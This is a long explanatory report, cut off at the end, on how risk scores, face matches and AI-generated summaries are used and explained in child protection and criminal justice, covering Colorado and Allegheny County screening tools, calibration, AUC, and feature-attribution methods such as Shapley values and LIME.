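# Explainability in high-stakes decision support: understanding, challenging and reviewing AI outputs in safeguarding and criminal justice

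## What the tools do, and who has to understand them

Explainability is the extent to which people can understand how an AI system arrived at an output. It matters a great deal where public bodies use AI for *decision support*, meaning software whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. Child protection agencies, police forces, courts, prisons and hospitals all use such software.

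In county offices in Colorado, teams of about five social workers meet on weekday mornings to go through new reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the home or close the report. In the county that Grimon and Mills (2025) studied in *Better Together?*, about 30 percent of reports lead to an investigation. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed the discussion of 207 reports in another Colorado county. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's past and four and a half on the new allegation, and the quickest decision took one minute. Most teams had to decide on ambiguous information, because callers often did not know or did not mention key details, and some were parents in the middle of a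 divorce. Some teams also saw a score from 1 to 20 that ranked the child by the predicted chance of removal from home within two years.

### Scores, matches and summaries

That number is a *risk score*: it ranks cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, an explainer on the scores that criminal courts use, describes how developers build one. They lay out past cases like a spreadsheet, with one row per person. Some columns hold *features*, the items of information that the model uses as input, such as age and the number of earlier arrests. Another column holds the *predicted outcome*, the recorded event that developers train the model to predict, such as rearrest within two years. Training means finding the weights that best fit the features to the outcome across all the rows. For two features and a common type of model, logistic regression, the result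 is a formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁ × age + w₂ × earlier arrests

Here p is the predicted chance of rearrest and the three w's are the weights. Real tools use more features, and most convert p into a band or a point on a scale. Judges see these scores at bail and sentencing, and so do parole boards. Prison services use scores to help assign security levels. COMPAS, a commercial tool that sentencing courts now consult, began as case-management software for corrections departments.

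The outcome a tool predicts is often a stand-in for the harm that matters. Since 2016, hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have worked with a tool that condenses hundreds of items of administrative data into one score (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that the tool was trained to estimate the probability that an investigation will end with the child's placement outside the home. Placement is an action the authorities take, and a lot of harm never leads to it.

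A *match* links a piece of evidence to an entry in a database. Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for stored photographs and returns the closest candidates, usually with a similarity figure. Trafficking investigators can use related techniques to link the background of a photograph to a particular hotel room, or to group online adverts that probably come from the same source. The similarity figure measures how alike two images are, not the chance that they show the same person, which also depends on whether that person is in the database. *AI Across the Criminal Justice System* (MacKenzie and Wallace, 2026) therefore distinguishes a match that gives police a lead from a match that prosecutors offer at trial as proof of identity, and says the second kind needs full testing for reliability. It also cites a wrongful arrest in Michigan that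 involved flawed face recognition.

The newest outputs are *written summaries* generated by large language models. Dozens of English councils are piloting tools that record a social care assessment, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026, *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the British charity CARE, gives a figure of 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children in the UK, now attaches an AI summary to referrals from its online portal. In the United States, the Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence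 and the Justice System* lists summarising court documents among current uses.

Errors in summaries are hard to spot because nothing in the text shows that a sentence is false or that something has been left out. CARE mentions erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in official records. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in AI-generated descriptions of men than of women, and that the summaries were more likely to omit or play down similar needs in women.

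### Five parties and what each needs to know

Front-line workers have to decide, often within minutes, how much weight to give the output. To do that, they need to know what it estimates, which records went into it and which did not. This is more basic than knowing the reasons for any one score, and workers often lack it. The Colorado teams that Eiermann and colleagues recorded had three hours of training, yet some members did not know which administrative records the score drew on. Scales can also mislead. The Appeal describes a pretrial tool in the US federal courts that sorts people into five levels. A judge might take level 5 to mean near-certain trouble, but fewer than 20 percent of people in the top group are charged with a new offence while on release.

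The affected person may not know that a decision was made. When the Colorado teams close a report about a family, the family often never learns that anyone reported them. Someone who finds out needs to know that a tool played a part, what information it used about them, whether that information was correct and what they can do about the decision. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) doubt that developers will supply this unprompted, because companies have reasons to make explanations useful to the professionals who work with their systems but few reasons to help the people affected challenge decisions.

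A lawyer or advocate needs enough information to test the tool itself. MacKenzie and Wallace expect competent defence counsel to request source code and technical documentation, challenge training data and error rates, and retain experts, whom poor defendants can rarely afford without the court's help. Documents alone may not be enough. Mansi and colleagues point to research on public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it, partly because they could not work out how people developed and used it.

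Supervisors, judges, inspectors and complaints bodies may review the decision afterwards. They need a record of what the worker saw and why the worker followed or departed from it. For AI-processed digital evidence, MacKenzie and Wallace want the parties to document the original file, the tool and its version, the settings and the output. A reviewer who has the score without the reasoning can also distort decisions. One Colorado team worried that a supervisor would overturn its choice to close a report "because of the score".

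The agency chose the tool and has to answer for it, so it needs to know how often the tool errs over thousands of cases, for whom, and whether that is changing. The UK government has confirmed that central government organisations will publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions about people, with narrow exemptions. But English councils run most children's social care, and they decide for themselves whether to adopt predictive tools. Their staff may be unwilling to use them. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 UK social work professionals, all of whom opposed algorithmic decision systems in their field, many after years of technology that managers had oversold. Responsibility also tends to fall on the individual worker. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding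 that social workers assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools, although they differ significantly on how reliable the tools are.

### Explanation and justification

In this report, an *explanation* is an account of how an output came about, in terms a person can follow. In everyday use, someone who demands an explanation usually wants good reasons as well. Mansi and colleagues note that technical and legal specialists do not agree on what information counts as an explanation.

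Suppose an agency scores each report from a table: two points for each earlier referral, up to five referrals; three points if the agency has removed a child from the household before; and one point if there is a child under two. This is an *interpretable model*, a model simple enough for a person to follow how it gets from inputs to output. A screener could add up the score by hand. Nobody could do that with a model that combines hundreds of features in complicated ways, so the agency would need a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the output that a second method produces after the model has run. Such a method might change one feature at a time and record how far the score moves. The explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about how the model works.

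Explaining one output is also different from explaining a whole model. The points table explains the whole model, and anyone can see from it that earlier referrals supply up to ten of the 14 points. The statement "This family scored 12, and eight of the points came from four earlier referrals" explains one output. A parent could use that statement to object that two of the referrals concerned another family with the same surname. It would be little use to an agency that wants to know whether the tool generally scores poor families too high, because that pattern only shows across many cases.

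Suppose the caller's complaint about this family is that the house is untidy, which state law does not count as abuse or neglect. The score of 12 has a complete and accurate explanation, but an investigation would still have no lawful ground. The explanation does not provide a *justification*, the reasons why a decision is right or lawful. Grimon and Mills describe training that prepared workers for this situation. A child with a long history would probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the legal standard. Conversely, state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and the score is low. In the untidy-house case, the team must still answer the legal question itself, though the explanation helps a little by showing that 11 of the 12 points came from the family's past, one from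 the age of a child, and none from what the caller alleged.

A simple model can still be a poor one. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) describes a US child welfare agency that used a list of indicators to assess whether foster children over ten were at risk of sex trafficking. Staff selected the indicators themselves, so they could see what determined the result. But 15 participants, three quarters of those in the study, said that the tool missed context and that some indicators could be present without the child being trafficked.

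### Why these settings are hard

Missed cases and false alarms both do harm. Grimon and Mills calculate from California data that most first-time confirmed victims of maltreatment had an earlier report that nobody investigated. They also cite an estimate that agencies investigate about 37 percent of American children before adulthood, which puts a great many families through intrusive visits. If an agency using a given tool lowers the score at which it investigates, it will miss fewer victims but investigate more safe homes. Courts face the same trade-off. A defendant wrongly detained before trial may lose a job and, as The Appeal notes, may become more likely to be convicted.

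The data these tools use are largely records of people's contact with the state. Arrest records show where police made arrests, which depends on where they patrolled as well as on who broke the law, and many tools use arrests both as a feature and as the predicted outcome. Someone whom police have stopped many times therefore looks riskier, and a further arrest seems to confirm it. In child protection, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that predictive models have turned risk into a function of client characteristics in earlier cases, at the expense of a family's own circumstances. An explanation may accurately list "four earlier referrals" as a reason for a score without showing whether the family was dangerous or had only been under scrutiny.

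Agencies also rarely learn what would have happened if they had decided differently. As *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) points out, the decision to investigate can change how likely the predicted outcome is. If a child with a high score gets a visit and some help and then stays safely at home, either the score was wrong or the visit worked, and the case file may not show which. If the team closes the report, later harm may never reach the records. Workers therefore get poor feedback, and experience alone will not teach them much about when to trust a score.

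### The case for explainability

The usual argument for explanations runs as a chain:

1. Tools make errors.
2. People can correct an error only if they can see it.
3. Explanations make errors visible.
4. Explanations therefore make decisions better and fairer.

Tools make errors, but people may not need an explanation to see and correct them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that decisions based only on the predictions of the Allegheny hotline's tool would have been racially biased, and that staff reduced the bias by overriding erroneous predictions. The screeners had minimal information about how the tool worked, but they also had the caller's account, which probably let them notice when a score did not fit.

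Explanations expose some errors better than others. A list of reasons can help a worker notice a referral that belongs to another family. It is much less likely to reveal a bias in policing, because the arrests on the list really happened. Similarly, citations beside each sentence of a summary do not point to a page that the summary left out. Even when an error is visible, someone needs the time and authority to act on it. A plausible explanation may also make a worker more willing to follow a wrong output, which is one form of *over-reliance*. These effects need to be tested empirically, and they may differ between scores, matches and summaries.

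Another argument for explanations is that people who stand to lose their liberty or their children should be able to answer the case against them. MacKenzie and Wallace write that when a defendant cannot examine the basis of an AI-generated conclusion, the right to cross-examination becomes "largely theoretical". This would be a reason to demand explanations even if they never improved predictions, provided they helped the person challenge the conclusion.

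## Reading a risk score that comes without reasons

Two Colorado counties have given screening teams a risk score without reasons. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at Auckland University of Technology's Centre for Social Data Analytics built both tools. One is in Douglas County, where Eiermann and colleagues made their transcripts. Grimon and Mills ran their trial in the other county, which they do not name, but a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer County.

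Before giving such a number any weight, a worker needs to know what outcome it predicts, over what period, from which records, what those records leave out, and what probability the number stands for. For these two tools the answers are:

| | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Removal of the child from home | Removal of the child from home |
| Period | Two years from the report | Two years from the report |
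| Features | Several hundred: the household's child welfare history, demographics, some social services data | 460, from child welfare and public benefits records |
| Training cases | About 500,000 from 2010–2014, from this and other counties in the state | Records from the Denver area, without Douglas County |
| Left out | The current allegation; race, ethnicity and disability | The current allegation; parents' criminal records |
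| Chance of removal | Under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15, 48% at 20 | Under 5% at scores below 9, 35% at 20 |

The most important information missing from the score is the current allegation. In Larimer County, the text of a new report never reaches the state servers that compute the score. Two children with the same history therefore get the same score, even if one caller describes an untidy kitchen and the other a broken arm. About 29 percent of the children in the trial had no family history with the agency, and for them a low score may reflect little more than a lack of records.

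Both tools use a form of regression with hundreds of features. With that many, ordinary fitting tends to pick up accidents in the training data, so the developers used a *regularised* version called the lasso. It chooses the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

misfit to past cases + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The second part is a penalty on every nonzero weight, and λ sets how strong it is. A feature that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The model is still a weighted sum, so the developers could have calculated how much each feature added to a particular child's score. They chose the lasso in Larimer County because it ran quickly, and the interface gave no reasons for the scores. The full list of candidate features is public, but the designers agreed with the county not to disclose which ones the model kept.

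### What a 15 stands for

The Larimer tool sorts children into 20 bands of roughly equal size, so a child who scores 15 ranks above about 70 percent of the others. About 14 percent of children with that score would leave home within two years, although someone who hears "15 out of 20" might think the chance is 75 percent. Even at the top score of 20, slightly more than half would stay at home, and in Douglas County nearly two thirds would.

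The steps between scores are also uneven. The chance of removal rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by another 34 between 15 and 20. The Larimer screen can also mislead because it gives most prominence to the highest score among the children in a household. In a sample screen that Grimon and Mills reproduce, three children have scores of 16, 15 and 17, and the large 17 at the top is one child's rank, not a measure of the family's overall risk.

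Both counties put the percentages on the same screen as the score, but this did not have much effect. Larimer workers knew that the chance of removal rose unevenly with the score, but they appear to have discussed only the 1–20 score itself. Eiermann and colleagues did not hear anyone in Douglas County use the percentages either.

The percentages can also go out of date. They are correct only if the tool is *calibrated*, meaning that about 14 percent of children given a 14 percent chance of removal are removed from home. Calibration depends on how the agency behaves as well as how families behave. Douglas County's investigation rate fell by 8–10 percent between 2020 and 2025, as the agency tried to correct the over-reporting of families of color. If fewer investigations mean fewer removals, an old figure of 35 percent will be too high until somebody recalculates it.

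Developers usually summarise accuracy with a different number, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Take at random one child whom the authorities later removed and one whom they did not. The AUC is the chance that the removed child had the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Here S₁ is the removed child's score and S₀ is the other child's. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The Larimer model's AUC is 0.76, so it ranks about three in four pairs correctly. Grimon and Mills call this good discrimination, and it is a little better than the 0.72 they cite for the Allegheny tool.

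An AUC of 0.76 means that, given one child who had the predicted outcome and one who did not, the score ranks the first child higher about 76 percent of the time. It does not mean that 76 percent of the predictions are right. Nor does it measure calibration. If the developers halved every predicted probability, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the children would not change, although a 14 percent chance would now appear as 7 percent. Many of the pairs are also easy to rank, such as a child with a dozen earlier reports and a child with none, so a team that cannot decide between two similar families should not assume that the score will order them correctly three times in four.

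### Removal as a stand-in for harm

Removal is an imperfect stand-in for harm, but it requires a judge's order, and the developers chose it because it is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. Other measures can be worse. The first version of the Allegheny tool also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. Later versions dropped this prediction because, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

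There is also some outside evidence for it. Grimon and Mills compared the Larimer scores with hospital records that the developers did not have. Among children whose scores the teams did not see, those with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment, and the pattern was similar across the main racial, gender and income groups. So the score does carry information about harm, but some families may still score high mainly because the agency has watched them closely.

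People who work with such scores have raised that objection too. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, where the tool had been in use for about five years. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement is bound to increase the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. A supervisor described reports about truant teenagers that received high scores because of the family's records with various programmes, even though missing school did not put a 15-year-old in danger.

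The two-year forecast period also caused trouble, because screeners have to judge whether a child is safe now. Some thought it wrong in principle to base that decision on a longer forecast, while others were willing to consider the forecast but did not know how to combine it with what the caller had said. The county intended the tool to assess long-term risk and the worker to assess immediate safety. That seems a reasonable division of labour, but no one had explained to the workers how to carry it out.

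The forecast is also ambiguous because investigating can itself change the outcome. The 14 percent is an average over past children with that score, only some of whom the agency investigated, so it is neither the chance of removal if the team closes the report nor the chance if it sends someone. The team would need both figures to work out what a visit would achieve.

### What workers made of the number

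The Douglas County teams looked up the score after they had discussed the report and reached an initial view. If the score matched that view, they said so and went on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues observed no case in which workers questioned a score that matched their own assessment, so if the score and the team had both been wrong in the same way, the workers would probably not have noticed.

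Scores in the middle of the range irritated workers. One team that could not decide on a complicated report looked up the score, found an 8, and took it to reflect their own uncertainty. Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. A third called such scores useless. The 8 was more informative than it seemed, since fewer than one in twenty children with scores below 9 were likely to leave home within two years. But the complaints were reasonable, because the percentages differ only moderately across the middle of the scale and no rule linked any of them to a decision.

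The teams paid the most attention to surprising scores, and sometimes guessed the score before looking. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked whether the family had much history, heard that it was not too bad, and stuck with 8. More often, workers came up with reasons why the tool had gone wrong. Some said that the score could not reflect a recent divorce or an injury described in the new report, and they were right, because the tool had no access to the report. Others suspected that the tool gave too much weight to parents' drinking, but could not check this.

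The teams had parents' court records in front of them and tended to assume, wrongly, that the tool used them too. One worker explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge, although the tool had no data on criminal records. A worker who thinks the score already includes a father's convictions may see no need to weigh them separately, and the convictions would then play no part in the decision.

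High scores changed only two decisions, in both cases by prompting workers to reconsider evidence they already had. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, one worker urged the others to take seriously that the source could not rule out abuse as the cause of some cuts. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable enough to contact the colleagues on that case and propose a joint investigation.

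Across the transcripts, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate (p = 0.72). They take this to confirm that scores rarely made workers reconsider. The transcripts support that reading, but the statistic is weaker evidence than it seems. The Larimer trial also found almost no relationship between scores and investigations, even though the tool did make a difference there. The recordings come from one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew researchers would study the recordings.

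Workers in Allegheny County had longer experience with their tool but still misunderstood parts of the model. Officials had deliberately told workers little about it, fearing that they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers investigated for themselves by betting on scores, comparing notes about odd ones, and running the tool with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They correctly learned, for instance, that earlier reports and younger children raise the score. But they also believed that every extra person on a report raises it, whereas Kawakami and colleagues found that the number of children has a negative weight. Several thought that the allegation made little or no difference, although the Allegheny tool, unlike those in Colorado, has used broad categories of allegation since 2018.

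Secrecy may not have prevented manipulation. One worker, who knew that the type of allegation affected the score, was careful not to enter too many allegations when they might raise it unfairly. Workers had theories about the score despite the secrecy, and better information would at least have made those theories more accurate. They asked for more information, including which factors were driving a score.

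People's accounts of how a score influences them are not very reliable. One Allegheny screener told the researchers that the tool had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the level at which the county required an investigation. Several workers felt that managers were monitoring how often they disagreed with the tool, and some followed it against their own judgement for that reason. Knowing how the score worked would not have removed that pressure.

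### A trial of scores without reasons

The Larimer trial was designed to test whether children end up safer, which interviews and transcripts cannot show. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups when it was first reported, and the household stayed in that group for any later reports. The analysis covers 4,681 children. The team heard each new report read aloud, opened the tool and then deliberated. The tool displayed scores only for households in one of the groups. Workers could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

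Grimon and Mills then tracked the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were available to the team had 21 percent fewer injury admissions, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment. For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial did 0.46 standard deviations worse on that index than those who did not.

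The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. When teams with the score closed a report, the children later had fewer of these hospital visits than children whose reports the other teams closed. Investigators sent by teams with the score found an injury on about 11 percent of children, compared with 6 percent in the group without scores.

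It is odd for a score to improve decisions if people do not follow it. Grimon and Mills favour the explanation that the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's history and freed them to think about the new allegation. The discussion notes partly fit this explanation. With the score available, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words that separate past from present, such as "prior" and "new". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

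There are good reasons not to investigate every child with a high score. Thirty percent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, the children would have done no better than they did when teams made the decisions, and the agency would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families.

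This is stronger evidence than anything else available on these tools, but it has limits. The injury result is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.068), and its margin of error runs from about seven fewer admissions per 100 children to no reduction. The result for the combined index is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the researchers had preregistered only its six components, not the index itself. They found no clear effect on removals or repeat reports, and the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. Hospital visits are an indirect measure of maltreatment. The teams also necessarily knew which families had scores.

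The results on race need particular caution because the sample contained only about 170 Black children, and some comparisons rest on groups as small as 23. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children with similar scores, while the rates were about the same with the tool. Investigations of Black children overall fell by an estimated 13 points, with a wide margin of error. The gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income also appeared to shrink by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result that was caused by a software error. The Allegheny review quotes racial figures from a 2022 draft, which the more cautious figures in the 2026 version supersede.

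### Why the two counties differ

The counties' results differ partly because the researchers measured different things. They listened for decisions that changed after someone read out a score in Douglas County, and counted hospital visits in Larimer County. If the score works by redirecting a discussion, it may do so without anyone changing their mind, and a transcript would not show what the team would have said without the score.

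The timing of the score probably matters as well. Larimer teams saw it before they deliberated. Douglas teams saw it after they had formed a view, when it could no longer affect which questions they asked and a surprising score was something to explain away. Larimer workers also knew what went into the tool, whereas Douglas workers were often unsure.

Douglas County's own randomised trial began in February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, the project page of the tool's developers at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Eiermann and colleagues cite its finding that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, and the Allegheny review puts the time saved on each report at about 5 percent. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and families who came back could move between groups, so it could not reliably detect effects on children, and the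 tool may have helped them without anyone being able to tell. Chance may also have exaggerated the Larimer result. Nobody has run an experiment in which one agency shows the same score to some teams before discussion and to others after it, which would settle the matter.

### Do workers need reasons?

The Larimer teams received no explanation of why any child's score was high, yet the children appear to have been safer. If the result holds up, a tool can do some good without giving reasons for individual scores.

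The workers did, however, know what the tool predicted and what kinds of records it used, and they could look up nearly all of those records themselves. At the end of the trial, supervisors could still correctly say that the tool summarised only a family's history. A worker who knows this can tell what to add, which is everything the caller has just said. The false theories in Douglas and Allegheny Counties arose where people lacked such knowledge. This suggests that an agency should explain the tool as a whole before it spends money on explaining each score. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, propose training in which workers practise on past cases and get immediate feedback, but they had only sketched the exercises, not tested them.

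The trial cannot show whether reasons would have helped further, because no group received them. Reasons might have prevented some bad guesses by workers about surprising scores. They might also have drawn attention back to the family's history, although the benefit seems to have come from looking beyond it. Their effect could also differ in other settings. The Larimer teams had about five people, a full case file and time to talk, whereas someone working alone with less information would have fewer ways to notice that a score did not fit.

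## Getting reasons for a score

The teams in the Larimer County trial saw only a score, although screeners there had asked for more. When researchers had the teams try the tool on old cases, one team wished it knew "how we got to the score". *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes that session and the prototype that followed, which showed reasons next to each score.

There are several ways to produce reasons, and they answer different questions. An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an agency predicts the chance that the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, using a logistic regression with four features:

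log-odds = −3.0 + 0.4 × earlier referrals + 0.9 if the agency has removed a sibling + 0.5 if the child is under three + 0.3 if the household receives benefits

The logistic regression formula given earlier converts the log-odds, which are its weighted sum z, into a probability. Log-odds of zero mean a 50 percent chance, and negative values mean a lower chance. The child in the example is under three and has four earlier referrals, the household receives benefits, and no sibling has been removed. The log-odds are −3.0 + 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 = −0.6, which is a 35 percent chance. These numbers are all made up.

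### Models that a person can work through

The agency could print this model as a points sheet. Multiplying the weights by ten gives 4 points for each earlier referral, 9 for a removed sibling, 5 for a child under three and 3 for benefits. The family has 16 + 5 + 3 = 24 points. A table on the same sheet would convert 0 points to a 5 percent chance, 10 points to 12 percent, 20 points to 27 percent and 24 points to 35 percent. Anyone with the sheet could see how much a mistaken entry would change the result.

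Developers often round the points so that people can add them up in their heads. Here they might give 1 point for each referral, 2 for a removed sibling and 1 for each of the other two features, with each point worth 0.4. The family has 6 points and, by luck, still gets 35 percent. A family with two referrals and a removed sibling would get 20 percent instead of 21. Rounding makes the model only slightly less accurate here, but the loss of accuracy could be larger in a model with more features.

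A small decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions. The software picks the question that best separates past cases with the predicted outcome from those without it, then does the same within each group. In a tree for this agency, the first question might be whether the child has three or more earlier referrals. If so, the next might be whether the child is under three, with a predicted chance of 34 percent for yes and 22 percent for no. The reason for a score is the path through the tree, which for this family is "three or more referrals, child under three".

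The path is easy to follow, but it does not show how much each answer counted. Trees also split cases at fixed thresholds, so a child with three referrals gets the same score as one with eight, while a child with two goes down a different branch. Benefits do not appear on this path, but they may still be related to the score if poorer families are referred more often.

The sheet and the tree do not show what is unusual about this family. For example, someone who sees five points for a young child cannot tell whether this is unusual without knowing how many other children get them.

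### Contributions depend on the comparison

A feature contribution measures how far a feature moved the score from a stated baseline. For a model that is a weighted sum, the calculation is simple:

contribution = weight × (this case's value − baseline value)

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give this formula with the average case as the baseline. Suppose the average report in the invented county involves one earlier referral, and 10 percent of reports involve a removed sibling, 30 percent a child under three and 50 percent a household on benefits. The average case then has log-odds of −2.21, or a chance of about 10 percent. The family's four referrals contribute 0.4 × (4 − 1) = +1.2. The other contributions are +0.35 for the child's age, +0.15 for benefits and −0.09 because no sibling has been removed. The contributions add up to 1.61, exactly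 the difference between the average case's log-odds of −2.21 and the family's −0.6.

The agency could have chosen a different baseline. The table adds two others, a case with zero for every feature and the average for families the agency already knows well (five referrals, 30 percent with a removed sibling, 30 percent with a child under three, 70 percent on benefits).

| | Average report | All zeros | Families known to the agency |
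|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier referrals | +1.20 | +1.60 | −0.40 |
| No removed sibling | −0.09 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Child under three | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Household on benefits | +0.15 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| Chance for the baseline case | 10% | 5% | 41% |
| Chance for this family | 35% | 35% | 35% |

All three columns are correct. In the last one, the four referrals lower the score because the typical family in that group has five. This can happen with real tools. MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* reports Zytek's warning that three past referrals may reduce a child's score if the average in the database is higher. A screener who sees that may stop trusting a model that is working correctly. Showing the comparison group on the screen would help, for example "compared with the average report this year".

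The all-zeros baseline also makes a feature's contribution depend on how the feature is coded, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with gender. In the invented model, a programmer could record "child is three or over" instead of "child is under three" and adjust the weights so that every family gets the same score as before. This child would then have a zero for age, so the contribution of age would fall from +0.5 to zero. Measured against the average report, it would stay at +0.35.

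### Shapley values

Few people think in log-odds, but when contributions are converted into percentages, a feature's apparent contribution depends on the order in which the features are added. The chance for the average report is 9.9 percent. Adding the family's four referrals first raises it to 26.7 percent, a gain of 16.8 percentage points. Adding the other three features first raises it to 14.2 percent, and the same referrals then raise it to 35.4 percent, a gain of 21.2 points.

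The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over every possible order. If the other three features are treated as one block, there are only two orders. The referrals get (16.8 + 21.2) / 2 = 19.0 points and the block gets 6.5, which together make up the 25.5 points between the average report and this family. For n separate features the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

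Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when feature i is added to S, and the first is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee based the widely used method SHAP on this formula. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the output, and a missing feature's contribution must be zero. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its contribution must not fall.

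The method is less settled than the proof suggests, because somebody must first decide what the output is when a feature is "unknown". Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of contribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that all of them make such assumptions.

The calculation can also be very large. Four features form 16 possible sets, but 460 form more than 10^138, so software usually relies on sampling or shortcuts. For tools that calculate a weighted sum, such as the Colorado tools, the simple formula above gives the Shapley values directly, provided that the software fills in the values of unknown features without regard to the known ones.

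### When two features overlap

That last condition matters because features are often correlated. Suppose the agency retrains its model and benefits end up with a weight of zero, but families on benefits have 1.5 earlier referrals on average and other families have 0.5.

The *marginal* approach fills in unknown features from the whole population, so benefits contribute nothing. The *conditional* approach fills them in using what is already known. Someone who knows only that a family receives benefits will expect 1.5 referrals instead of 1, which raises the log-odds by 0.2. Averaged over the two orders, benefits contribute +0.1 and referrals +1.1, although the model no longer uses benefits. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach spreads credit among correlated features.

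*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) finds both approaches useful, the first for explaining a model and the second for discovering relationships in the world. A parent who asks whether the tool counted benefits against the family is asking about the model, so the marginal approach fits better. But as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows, this approach can run the model on combinations of features that rarely occur, such as a newborn with twelve earlier referrals. The training data give little guide to what the output should be in such cases.

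Overlap between features can also change which one gets credit for a score. Suppose the agency also counts earlier investigations, and nearly every family has as many investigations as referrals. A weight of 0.4 on referrals and none on investigations gives almost the same predictions as the reverse, or as 0.2 on each. The family's +1.2 could therefore appear under referrals, under investigations or be split equally between them. The lasso, which the Colorado tools use, tends to keep one of two near-duplicates and drop the other. Retraining such a tool could switch which one it keeps, and so change the stated reason for a score while hardly changing the score.

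### Approximating the model nearby

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, treats the model as a machine to experiment on. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula g to the results, choosing the g that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

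Here z is an altered copy, π(z) is the weight for closeness, f is the model and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas. Near the invented family, LIME would estimate that each referral adds about nine percentage points to the chance of removal. The estimate would be less than four points near the average report, because the curve that turns log-odds into percentages is flatter there.

Both answers describe the same model. LIME shows what moves the score in one neighbourhood, and whoever sets it up chooses the neighbourhood's size. Lundberg and Lee criticise the usual settings because they are rules of thumb, and the contributions they produce may not add up to the model's output. They worked out the weights that would make LIME's contributions equal the Shapley values.

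### What would have had to differ

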